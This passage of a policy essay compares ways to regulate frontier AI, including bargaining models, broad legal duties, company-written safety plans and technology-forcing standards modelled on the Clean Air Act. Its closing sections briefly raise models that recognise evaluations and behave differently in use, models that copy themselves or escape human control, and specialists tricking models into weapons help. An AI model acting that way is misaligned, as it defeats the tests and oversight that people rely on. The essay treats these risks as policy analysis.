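As in the earlier bargaining example, this gives 50% for a company that has done nothing and 30% for one that has volunteered an effort of 4.

Suppose the official bargains badly and accepts any offer that beats going to the legislature. If the company does nothing, the official can push the bill to a 50% chance of passing. That yields an expected effort of 5, minus 2.5 for the push, for a net value of 2.5. The company can then settle by offering slightly more than 2.5, about a quarter of what the law would require.

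The same official would do better to rule out deals from the start. With the costs from the same example, the company would then minimize its costs by volunteering an effort of about 4 to weaken the push for the bill, and risking the bill's passage. The official would get an expected effort of 5.8, or 4.9 after subtracting the cost of pushing. An official who bargains well should keep the option of a deal, because the company would agree to an effort of as much as 7.0.

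Fleckinger and Glachant also conclude, in general terms, that forbidding voluntary agreements in advance helps if the regulator's bargaining position is weak but does harm if it is strong. An administration that publicly opposes legislation probably has a weak position, since it has little reason to hold out for a law.

Egorov and Harstad (2017) model how self-regulation, public regulation and boycotts interact over time. They find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. When a regulator is active, companies self-regulate to prevent public rules, and the contest between companies and activists benefits the companies and harms the activists.

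### What a delay costs

Delay matters more in AI than in packaging because AI changes quickly. In 2024, eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047 and called its concerns "hypothetical". After the OpenAI hack, Wiener told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, compared the matter to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do". Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said SB 1047 would have let the state begin "setting up mandatory audits" and require companies to do more to prevent such incidents.

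A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The audit dates are consistent with that estimate, since the bill would have required audits from 2026 and Illinois will require them from 2028. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every six months, models in 2028 would handle tasks sixteen times as long as models in 2026 could.

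It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Wiener believes the bill would have covered it, but the hack happened in what would have been the first year of compulsory audits, and an auditor might easily not have started yet, or might have missed the problem. Two of the eight members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna argues that regulation belongs at the federal level, so he objects more to a state legislating than to legislating early.

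### Early rules and the wrong practices

Rapid change also supports the main objection to early law, Wu's point that a regulator who writes rules too soon may guess wrong. Companies will then spend money on the wrong safeguards and build their routines around them. Bommasani and colleagues think the internet's history suggests that early design choices can shape a technology for decades, which is a reason to act early but also to worry about choosing badly. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma": a premature response may entrench policies that don't work, while a late one leaves the public exposed.

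Both reports answer that a first law can serve mainly to gather evidence. In Ziosi and colleagues' account, SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, which government bodies can check. Legislators then use what they learn to write later laws. Bommasani and colleagues also want officials to be able to adjust the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, and to replace the measure those thresholds use if, for example, computing power stops being a good guide to danger.

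Suppose legislators can require one of two safety practices but can't tell which is better. The better one would be worth 10 a year and the other 2, and whichever they choose will stay in law permanently.

- **Choosing now,** they are right half the time, and can expect a total of 60 over ten years.
- **Waiting two years without learning anything,** they can expect 48.
- **Passing a reporting law now and choosing in two years,** they can expect 69, if the reporting law is worth 1 a year in itself and its reports raise their chance of being right to 80%.

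Waiting for the reports is worthwhile, though, only if they raise the chance of choosing correctly to at least about 66%. A reporting law with narrow definitions may miss the most useful events. California officials said, for example, that the OpenAI hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

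The reply also assumes that a second law follows. If the reporting law satisfies everyone and stays as it is, it is worth only 10 over the ten years. In this example, passing a reporting law is better than choosing a practice today only if the second law has at least an 85% chance of passing. It is better than waiting only if that chance is about 65% or more, assuming that legislators who wait are sure to choose a practice after two years.

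## The case for broad legal duties instead of detailed rules

Legislators have less need to pass a second law if the demands of the first can grow without amendment. A law can require a result, such as a safe product, and leave companies to work out how to achieve it, instead of listing the tests they must run. Drivers know exactly what is legal under a 70-mile-per-hour limit, but if the law requires "a reasonable speed", they have to consider the weather and the traffic, and may have to defend their choice in court.

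People who favor broad duties want AI developers to face real penalties, which a pending bill can't impose, without knowing exactly how little they could do to comply. Uncertain legal standards can lead a company to do more than the law requires if falling short is expensive. What counts as reasonable can also become stricter as safety methods improve, without another vote in the legislature.

### The general duty clause in US workplaces

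Most US workplace safety law consists of detailed standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the general duty clause, applies to hazards that no standard covers. It requires every employer to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*, Congress saw that OSHA couldn't write a standard for every type of job and meant the clause as a catchall.

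Fairfax (2003), in *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*, a letter from the agency, lists what OSHA must prove:

- The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard, and its own employees were exposed to it.
- The hazard was recognized.
- It was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

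OSHA must also show that the employer knew about the violation or should have known.

*OSHA’s General Duty Clause*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, explains that a company's own memos, safety rules and near-miss reports can help prove that it recognized a hazard. OSHA can't enforce an industry's voluntary standards under the clause, but it can use them as evidence that the industry knew about a danger and about a way to fix it. This puts pressure on companies that lag behind their industry, as SB 1047's comparison with similar developers would have. But a company also creates evidence against itself when it writes down its worries. An AI developer under such a clause might prefer not to look for dangers that nobody else had noticed, unless the law also required it to test for them.

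The fourth element can be hard to prove. In *Americold Logistics*, an OSHRC case about a March 2023 incident, a judge ruled against OSHA partly because some of its proposed fixes only described a desired result or were too vague to assess. So a regulator enforcing a broad duty still has to write detailed rules, one case at a time and after the event. In AI, it would have to name a safeguard the developer should have used and show that it was feasible, which may be impossible if researchers haven't solved the problem yet.

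The fines are also small. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. Neither would matter much to a company that spends $10 million testing each model.

According to the compliance company J. J. Keller, OSHA also must not use the clause where a standard already applies to the hazard, and normally must not use it to demand more than a standard does. A weak standard can therefore limit what companies have to do, because it replaces an open-ended duty with a fixed one.

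### Who has to prove that more was possible

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, British courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under section 40, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Courts can impose unlimited fines on employers who breach the duty.

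Under the general duty clause in the United States, the government has to prove that an employer could feasibly have done more. A federal appeals court explained in an opinion on Justia that the government has this burden because the clause is so broad that an employer may not know which hazard the government means until the government names a specific way to remove it. The court also noted that Congress wanted to hold employers responsible only for preventable hazards. According to Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause*, when OSHA writes a detailed standard, it has to show then that the fix is feasible, and an employer who later contests a violation has to explain why the fix wouldn't work.

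The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that costs $20 million. If it doesn't adopt the safeguard, it will certainly face a case with a possible fine of $40 million. There is a 40% chance that the evidence will show the safeguard was practicable, a 30% chance that it will show the safeguard was not practicable, and a 30% chance that it will be inconclusive.

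| Who must prove the point | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | 40% | $16 million | Skips the safeguard |
| The developer | 70% | $28 million | Buys the safeguard |

In AI safety, evidence about what works is often inconclusive, and developers hold most of it, so the British approach of putting the burden of proof on the defendant would probably give a broad duty much more force. The objection is that a defendant shouldn't lose because it failed to prove a negative, especially if it is a small company that can't afford expert witnesses. That objection is weaker for a frontier developer, which employs many of the experts.

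### Britain's Financial Services Authority

Principles-based regulation applies the same idea to a whole industry. The regulator sets broad binding principles, companies work out how to apply them, and the regulator judges the results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, its best-known practitioner was the UK Financial Services Authority (FSA). *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) reported that many saw the FSA as "leading the way" and that it planned to rely much more on principles and less on detailed rules. In September 2007, savers queued to withdraw their money from branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that the FSA supervised.

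The legal scholar Julia Black describes the FSA's approach in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010). The FSA had sensible reasons for it. Detailed rules hadn't stopped companies from selling people unsuitable financial products, went out of date quickly, and encouraged companies to follow the letter of the law and ignore its purpose. But politicians also used the approach to attract business from New York to London. With large banks, the FSA mostly checked that they had risk procedures and reporting lines, and left business decisions to their managers. It was supposed to monitor Northern Rock closely and continuously, but its monitoring was remote and sporadic, while the organization as a whole assumed much more was going on. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told a parliamentary committee that all the political pressure had been to make regulation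 lighter.

Black doesn't conclude that the principles were to blame. In the same years, the FSA was strict with companies that sold financial products to the public, relying almost entirely on the principle that a company must treat its customers fairly. It set six outcomes that companies had to deliver and demanded evidence for each. Companies also had to send people posing as customers to check on their sales teams. The share of FSA enforcement actions that rested on principles alone rose from 30% in 2006–07 to 44% in 2007–08.

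The FSA was therefore strict with one part of the industry and lenient with another under the same set of principles. Black explains this partly by politics, since the public votes and big banks could move their wholesale business abroad. Frontier AI developers are more like the banks, because governments compete to host them. A broad duty would give officials a lot of discretion over companies that their own government may be pressing them to leave alone, and they could relax it more quietly than a detailed rule.

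After the crisis, the FSA kept its principles and changed how it supervised. It increased its supervisory staff by 30%. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential positions at financial companies and rejected 25. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Detailed rules didn't do well in the crisis either, as Black points out, so the crisis isn't evidence that more detailed rules would have saved the banks.

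### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which succeeded the FSA in consumer protection, went further with broad duties. Since July 2023, its Consumer Duty has required companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA says in *Our Consumer Duty focus areas* (updated May 2026) that it is relying on the duty "as much as possible rather than creating new prescriptive rules".

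Companies must report each year on their customers' outcomes and on what they will do about any problems, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes observations in relation to consumer duty board reports* (2026) describes. The FCA reviewed the first such reports from 180 companies. Some of the improvement plans had no deadlines and named nobody to carry them out, according to Insurance Age's *FCA reveals review findings of first annual Consumer Duty board reports*.

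Three years after the duty began, some companies still had trouble showing that they complied. An FCA review of 38 companies, published in July 2026, found that they had strengthened their oversight of products (Forvis Mazars, *Consumer Duty*). But they couldn't demonstrate whether their changes had improved customers' outcomes, which the law firm CMS's *FCA Review* describes as a notable weakness. A separate review that month found that some companies hadn't clearly defined good and poor outcomes (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring*, 2026).

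These reviews examine companies' procedures, so they can't show whether customers are better off than they would have been under detailed rules. They do suggest that some of the extra effort goes into documentation. Linklaters' *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration* observed that many of the FCA's criticisms in an earlier review of banks were about evidence rather than conduct. A company that doesn't know what will satisfy its regulator may document more, which is cheaper than changing its products.

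### Plans that companies write for themselves

A legislature that doesn't know which safeguards work can also require companies to find out. Under management-based regulation, a company must study its own risks and write a plan to reduce them. California's SB 53, which binds developers to safety plans they write themselves, is a law of this type.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation*. If companies in an industry are much alike, a regulator can tell them all to use the same technology. If it can measure the result it wants, such as the amount of pollution, it can set a target and let them choose the method. Management-based regulation is for industries where neither approach is easy. Coglianese and Lazer show with examples from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that it can work. They also warn that it takes more involvement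 from regulators than other methods, because officials have to step in at several stages and people disagree about what good management is. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) notes that regulators also have difficulty telling whether a company is planning responsibly.

The best evidence that planning rules change what companies do comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Fourteen US states passed laws requiring factories to plan how to prevent pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 factories, some under planning laws and some not, and found that toxic releases fell more at those that had to plan. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* studied nearly 6,500 factories over 16 years and estimated that a wider set of state pollution prevention programs cut releases by 11–15%.

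Comparing factories across states is a fairly good test, though states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, such as how much their residents object to pollution. The factories also reported the data themselves. A related paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that helping regulators monitor factories could raise or lower the releases that factories report. It found that technical help for factories worked best, which suggests that some polluted because they didn't know how to stop.

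These results probably overstate how well planning rules would work for AI. A factory that plans carefully may discover that it is wasting expensive chemicals, so the plan can pay for itself, and anyone can check whether its reported releases fell. An AI developer that looks for dangers is more likely to find reasons to delay a product, and there is no measure like pounds of toxic waste to show whether its plan reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

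### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments begin by requiring frontier AI developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers apply these principles, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements would become more specific as good practices emerge.

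Close oversight would go well beyond reading published documents. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Some requirements would also be specific from the start. Schuett and colleagues think that governments can already specify what information developers should report about their models, but they would let developers choose how to prevent misuse because the best techniques keep changing. For misuse, a standard could set a goal, such as how well a model must resist attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers.

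The proposal depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues set out openly:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
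- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The last assumption is easy to accept for companies worth billions of dollars. Schuett and colleagues admit that the fourth can be argued both ways. Companies with bad incentives will interpret a principle in their own favor, but they will also look for loopholes in a rule, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests.

The proposal depends most on the sixth assumption. Judging is often easier than designing, but it can still require experience that regulators lack. When New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with broader requirements for how buildings should perform, builders tried cheaper new materials. Neither they nor the regulators had enough experience to know whether the materials would keep water out. The materials let water in, and several thousand homes and apartment buildings were at risk of collapse,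 according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*. Officials judging a new AI safeguard could easily lack the necessary experience too, particularly if the safeguard fails only in rare circumstances or with more capable models.

US nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles. Regulators began with detailed requirements, but these didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and critics considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s, regulators moved to a more flexible approach. Schuett and colleagues point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the US military had developed it, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

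### Fear of the regulator and the demand for detail

A broad duty needs stronger enforcement than a clear rule to have any effect. In the earlier example, the fine for too little testing is $40 million, and a court might settle on any requirement between $8 million and $16 million. A company that cares only about money will spend the full $16 million if the regulator catches more than 40% of violators. Below that, it will do no testing and risk the fine. The same company will meet a clear requirement of $12 million as long as the regulator catches more than 30%. Between 30% and 40%, only the clear rule gets the company to test. The gap is probably wider in practice, because violations of a clear rule are easier to spot.

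Black argues that principles can't survive under a regulator that punishes every minor mistake, because companies will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. A regulator that wants to keep its principles has to consider whether a company made an honest effort. This complicates the case for using a broad duty to create uncertainty, since the more companies fear the duty, the harder they will push to have it spelled out.

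The FSA partly gave in to such demands. It let industry groups write guidance on how to apply its principles, and then confirmed some of it. Following confirmed guidance could shield a company from enforcement, although ignoring it wasn't in itself an offense. Companies need some guidance, but if following it is enough to protect them, they have little legal reason to do more than it recommends. In AI, only a handful of companies have the expertise to write the guidance, so they could end up setting their own minimum.

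Broad duties also suit some companies better than others. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who argued that regulators can negotiate over principles with companies that are well informed and well intentioned, but need clear rules for those that are neither. A careful developer might respond to a broad duty by testing more, while a careless one might argue that its $2 million budget is reasonable. A statute could deal with both by adding a general duty to a few fixed requirements, such as reporting incidents and guarding model weights. To keep companies from treating the fixed requirements as all they have to do, the statute would have to state that a company can meet every one and still break the general duty, a point on which OSHA's clause falls short.

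## The case for standards that demand more than current practice

A legislature can also require a precise result that no company can yet achieve. People who favor this approach think legislatures don't have to choose between a threat and a low minimum. In the earlier example, a developer that already spends $18 million on testing wouldn't have to do anything new under a law requiring $12 million. If the law instead requires a level of safety that neither developer can yet reach, even the careful one has to improve.

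Such a rule is a technology-forcing standard. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines it as an emissions limit with a deadline, which companies can meet only with technology that has worked in experiments or pilot projects but isn't ready for wide commercial use. The regulator leaves the choice of technology to the companies. Gerard and Lave's *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) uses the term more broadly, for any standard that existing technology can't meet. The difference matters because forcing companies to perfect a prototype is much more likely to succeed than forcing them to invent something.

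### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Los Angeles had started from the opposite principle. In the 1950s, a county lawyer advised that requiring pollution controls on new cars would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until someone had perfected and marketed a device. That gave carmakers a reason to keep such devices off the market. By the end of the decade, the inventor Eugene Houdry had built a basic catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust by passing it over metals that speed up chemical reactions, but carmakers didn't install it. In Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the law professor Ann Carlson recounts that the US government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market. California's early rules also required controls only once devices existed. According to an article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), independent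 companies developed four devices, but carmakers used none of them, and many of the developers left the field.

In 1970 Congress set limits on car emissions before carmakers had the technology to meet them. The Clean Air Act Amendments required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor, said industries would be asked to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Ford told Congress that, with the technology of the day, it could not keep producing cars after 1 January 1975.

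Carmakers then fought the law while improving the catalytic converter with suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard. The converter didn't work with leaded gasoline, so William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ordered gas stations to offer unleaded fuel from the start of 1975.

The Act allowed the EPA to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers couldn't meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings the agency held between 1972 and 1975 to find out whether they could. This was hard to judge, partly because a 1969 antitrust settlement barred the carmakers from sharing research on emissions controls. A federal appeals court ordered Ruckelshaus to grant the extra year, and in 1973 weaker interim standards replaced the original ones for 1975 models.

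California can set stricter car standards than the rest of the country if the EPA agrees, and it didn't want to wait. Ruckelshaus let it adopt limits for 1975 models that carmakers could meet only with catalysts. He reasoned that trying the technology in one state would keep up momentum at less risk to the country. According to the National Research Council, no new car sold in the United States in model year 1974 had a catalyst, but about 81% did the next year.

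The final limits took longer, because Congress postponed them in 1977.

| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile | Original deadline | Year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

In 1977 Congress also relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give these dates and report that amendments in 1990 required a further 60% cut by 1994, which would return the limit to the original 0.4 gram. The law's limits therefore took effect between 5 and 18 years after their original deadlines. But in the year of the first deadline, most new cars had a device that the industry had left unused for more than a decade.

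The converters also cost less than the industry had predicted. According to *& the West*, a Stanford publication, the Society of Automotive Engineers forecast that they could add $860 to the price and operating costs of a 1976 car, but later analyses found that the price rose by at most half that. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, reports that emissions per mile from new US vehicles have fallen by over 99% since federal standards began in 1967.

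### What the patents show

To test whether the standards had made companies more inventive, Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 patents on car emission controls between 1968 and 1998. Patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s, much as regulatory pressure did. In a later article, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) found that both carmakers and their suppliers had developed more advanced controls under the standards.

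The dip in the 1980s suggests that a technology-forcing standard loses much of its effect once companies have met it. Supporters of such standards see this as a reason to keep tightening them.

Patents are an imperfect measure, though, because a company can patent a device and still not put it in its cars. Patents on car safety technology rose and fell in the same pattern even though the government's attempt to require airbags in the 1970s failed.

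### A penalty too large to use

A carmaker needs the EPA's approval before it can sell a model, so a company that missed the 1975 deadline would have had to stop selling cars. The companies knew that closing the industry would be politically disastrous, so they had to guess whether the government would do it. The enacted law therefore worked partly as a threat, much like a bill that might or might not pass.

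In one respect, the statutory deadline was a better threat than a bill, because it would stay in place if legislators did nothing. Carmakers who wanted a delay had to win one in court and then get another from Congress, and meanwhile they had to prepare in case they lost.

Suppose a research program costs a company $50 million and has a 60% chance of meeting the standard in time. If the company misses the deadline and the government enforces the law, the company will lose $1 billion in sales. The program is worth its cost if the company thinks the chance of enforcement is at least 8.3%, since 60% of 8.3% of $1 billion is about $50 million. A company that puts the chance at 5% will not start the program. A fine of only $100 million would persuade it to start, as long as it was sure it would have to pay the fine if it missed the deadline.

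The chance of enforcement also depends on what other companies do. The government can hardly ban every carmaker if they all miss the deadline, but if one succeeds, people can still buy cars and the government can be strict with the rest. For example, if the chance of enforcement is 5% when everyone fails and 60% when a rival succeeds, a company should start the program if it sees even a 6% or 7% chance that a rival will meet the standard. A secret agreement not to try would keep all the companies fairly safe from enforcement, so the earlier antitrust case probably helped the Clean Air Act work.

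Companies judged the threat differently. General Motors (GM) and Ford invested heavily in emissions research. In a 2005 article summarized in *Regulator credibility*, Gerard and Lave suggested that Chrysler may have held back because it didn't believe regulators would enforce the Act.

The airbag rule is a useful comparison because it applied to the same companies in the same years. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required cars to protect people in front seats automatically by July 1973, and officials had made clear that they meant airbags. The following year the agency also approved a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up, and Ford chose that instead. GM sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. Airbags returned in the late 1980s, mostly because buyers had become willing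 to pay for them.

Gerard and Lave attribute the different outcomes to how the two agencies carried out their rules. NHTSA could postpone its own deadline, so carmakers had good reason to press it for more time. The EPA could grant only a one-year delay, and anything longer needed an act of Congress. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation doesn't examine the technology itself. Airbags may have been further from mass production than the converter was, even though GM had them in some cars by 1973. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the strength of the threat from the difficulty of the engineering.

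### California's electric car mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tried to force a much bigger change. It required zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery-powered cars, to make up 2% of the vehicles carmakers produced for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003, according to CARB's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004).

Electric cars were expensive and couldn't travel far on a charge, and the industry lobbied hard against the rule. In March 1996 the board replaced the quotas through 2002 with voluntary production goals and kept only the 10% quota for 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars*. In 1998 it began to give partial credit for extremely clean cars that still burned gasoline. In 2000 it voted unanimously to keep the mandate. A year later it changed the requirement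 to between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles from 2003, a range given in CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). Each time the board weakened the rule, carmakers had more reason to expect it to do so again.

People still disagree about why the mandate failed. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022) blames industry opposition and officials' lack of resolve. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the mandate overreach and says it led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development. Both explanations can be true, because officials find it hard to stand by a rule that companies can't obey at a reasonable price.

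The mandate did have some effect. It may have prompted GM to build the EV1, a pioneering electric car, according to Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024). GM continued the work it had begun under the deadline and launched the car at the end of 1996, after the board had dropped the quota for 1998. CARB turned towards hybrids to reduce emissions.

In August 2022, California adopted a second mandate. Two years later, Legal Planet estimated that the state would need an exponential increase in electric car sales to meet its targets. Congress has since overturned waivers that the state's stricter rules depended on.

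A standard is harder to enforce when customers side with the companies. Drivers hardly notice a catalytic converter, but early electric cars required them to accept a different and in some ways worse product, and few buyers chose GM's early airbags, which were optional.

### When technology forcing works

Hart reviewed the research on environmental rules and listed twelve conditions that make companies more likely to respond by innovating, though none guarantees success. The conditions include a credible threat of enforcement, competition within the industry, a promising technical route, and standards that specify a result but let companies choose the method. The three car rules can be compared on some of these.

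| Rule | What officials measured | State of the technology | Who could relax the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act limits | Grams of pollutant per mile | Prototype since the 1950s | The EPA for one year, then Congress |
| Airbag rule | Injuries to a dummy in a 30 mph crash | In 1,000 test cars by 1973 | The agency itself |
| Electric car mandate | Share of vehicles produced for sale | Expensive, with a short range | The board itself |

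All three had a measurable target, so measurement wasn't enough. The target also has to be demanding. Hart notes that US fuel economy standards in the 1990s and 2000s were so loose that carmakers used better engines to sell heavier and more powerful cars. Similarly, rules that require the "best available" technology spread the best existing methods through an industry but can give companies little reason to develop better ones.

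The measurement must also be hard to cheat. Before selling a model, carmakers have to show the EPA that it will stay within the emissions limits for 120,000 miles. The agency later tests cars already on the road and can order a recall if they fail. Volkswagen got around laboratory tests with software that detected them and cleaned up the exhaust only during tests. Hart treats this as innovation too, since weak enforcement can make it more profitable to develop ways around a rule than ways to comply.

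Outside suppliers make the threat more credible, because they profit from strict rules and have no existing products to protect. In Hart's account, Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to the car business, introduced the catalytic converter. After the 1970 Act, electric utilities predicted that the cost of scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from power plant smoke, would bankrupt them. The EPA helped pay for three pilot plants where equipment makers tested competing designs, and the scrubbers turned out to be inexpensive. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) concludes from the history of these controls that regulation did more for invention than public research money did. It also reports that companies invented in anticipation of regulation, which gives some support to the case for threats.

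A demanding standard can also win support from the companies that must meet it. By 2018, US makers of refrigeration equipment expected tighter limits on the greenhouse gases they used and had budgeted $5 billion over ten years for replacements. An industry association then asked for a "firm timetable", because a company that has paid to meet a standard doesn't want legislators to let its rivals avoid the expense.

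### What a standard for frontier AI would measure

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, since its developers compete intensely, spend heavily on research and are used to inventing things. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also supports demanding rules, using a theoretical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and others adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak rules that cover only the adapters can make the technology less safe, while stronger rules that also cover the creator can leave all the companies better off, because each can rely on the others to do their part.

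Some proposals resemble the Clean Air Act. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants governments to set red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. A developer whose system crossed one would have to withdraw it immediately and pay 10% of its annual revenue, Fortune (2023) reported. "If you violate the red lines, your company is at risk," Russell said. The severity of the penalty is also a weakness, because officials may hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use. They would hesitate less if customers could switch to a rival's system that had stayed within the lines.

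China came close to a technology-forcing rule for AI in 2023, when it announced regulations that required AI systems to output true information. Russell pointed out on a World Economic Forum podcast that language models had no way to do this, so some people interpreted the rules as a ban. Chinese companies have kept releasing language models, so the rules evidently haven't worked as a ban.

The main difficulty with a standard for catastrophic risk is that nobody has an agreed way to measure it, whereas people can at least check whether individual answers are true. *Building technology to drive AI governance* compares AI with cars. Regulators could set fuel economy standards because chassis dynamometers, machines that simulate the resistance of a road, let them repeat the same test on any car. AI has few tests of this kind. The EU AI Act requires standardized evaluations and California's SB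 53 sets similar expectations, but developers still largely decide how to measure their own systems, so their results are hard to compare.

A car also pollutes on every mile, so a tester can measure the harm directly. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be rare, so a good safety record is weak evidence that one won't happen. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a regulator would need a combined total of about 30,000 years of accident-free use by similar models.

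Regulators therefore have to measure something else that indicates danger, but researchers don't agree on what. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says it is an open question which system properties, if any, indicate risk reliably enough for regulators to target. It also warns that mandatory pre-release testing could create a false sense of security because the tests aren't yet robust.

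AI tests also have a version of the Volkswagen problem. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that as developers learn what evaluators look for, a model can end up tailored to the test and may behave very differently in use. A capable model might learn to recognize a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect one.

A legislature could still force progress on narrower problems that people can measure. Suppose the best current model withstands a team of specialists for 10 hours before they trick it into helping with a biological weapon. A law could require models to withstand 100 hours within two years and let developers choose the method. Rivals and outside security companies would have a reason to find one that works, and officials could enforce the requirement without determining the total risk. But a developer could meet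 this standard and still release a model that escapes human control, just as carmakers met the fuel economy rules with heavier cars. The deadline would also be hard to choose, because the roughly five years that the Clean Air Act gave carmakers would span several generations of AI models.

Others would improve the measurements first. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that clear standards are hard to write because there is no "three-point seat belt for AI" yet. It proposes positive incentives for safety work, to help develop the practices and benchmarks that a later mandate would need. Better tests will take money as well as time. METR, which evaluates AI models, often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. Legislators who didn't want to rely on incentives could apply technology forcing to the tests, by giving developers a deadline to produce evaluations that an outsider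 can repeat.

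## Do companies do more under threat? Evidence from pollution control

AI safety has no measure comparable to the one for toxic pollution. Since 1987, US law has required manufacturers to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they release, and the EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Many of these releases had no legal limit at the time, so researchers could see how much companies cut pollution voluntarily, both where a new rule seemed likely and where it didn't.

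### States with more conservationists

In theory, companies try to prevent a law when campaigners have a realistic chance of winning one. Maxwell and colleagues tested this by tracking releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992. They divided each state's releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that emitted most of the chemicals. To measure the threat of regulation, they counted members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents.

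Pollution might itself affect how many people join such groups or where they live. Maxwell and colleagues therefore predicted each state's membership from characteristics such as education and voting, and used the prediction in place of the actual number. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with releases about 5% below the average. States with more members also cut releases more over the period.

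This effect is small, since one extra member per thousand would raise membership in the average state by almost half. Meanwhile, releases per dollar of goods across the states were falling each year by about 9% of the average. The effect of the extra members was equal to between six and seven months of that decline.

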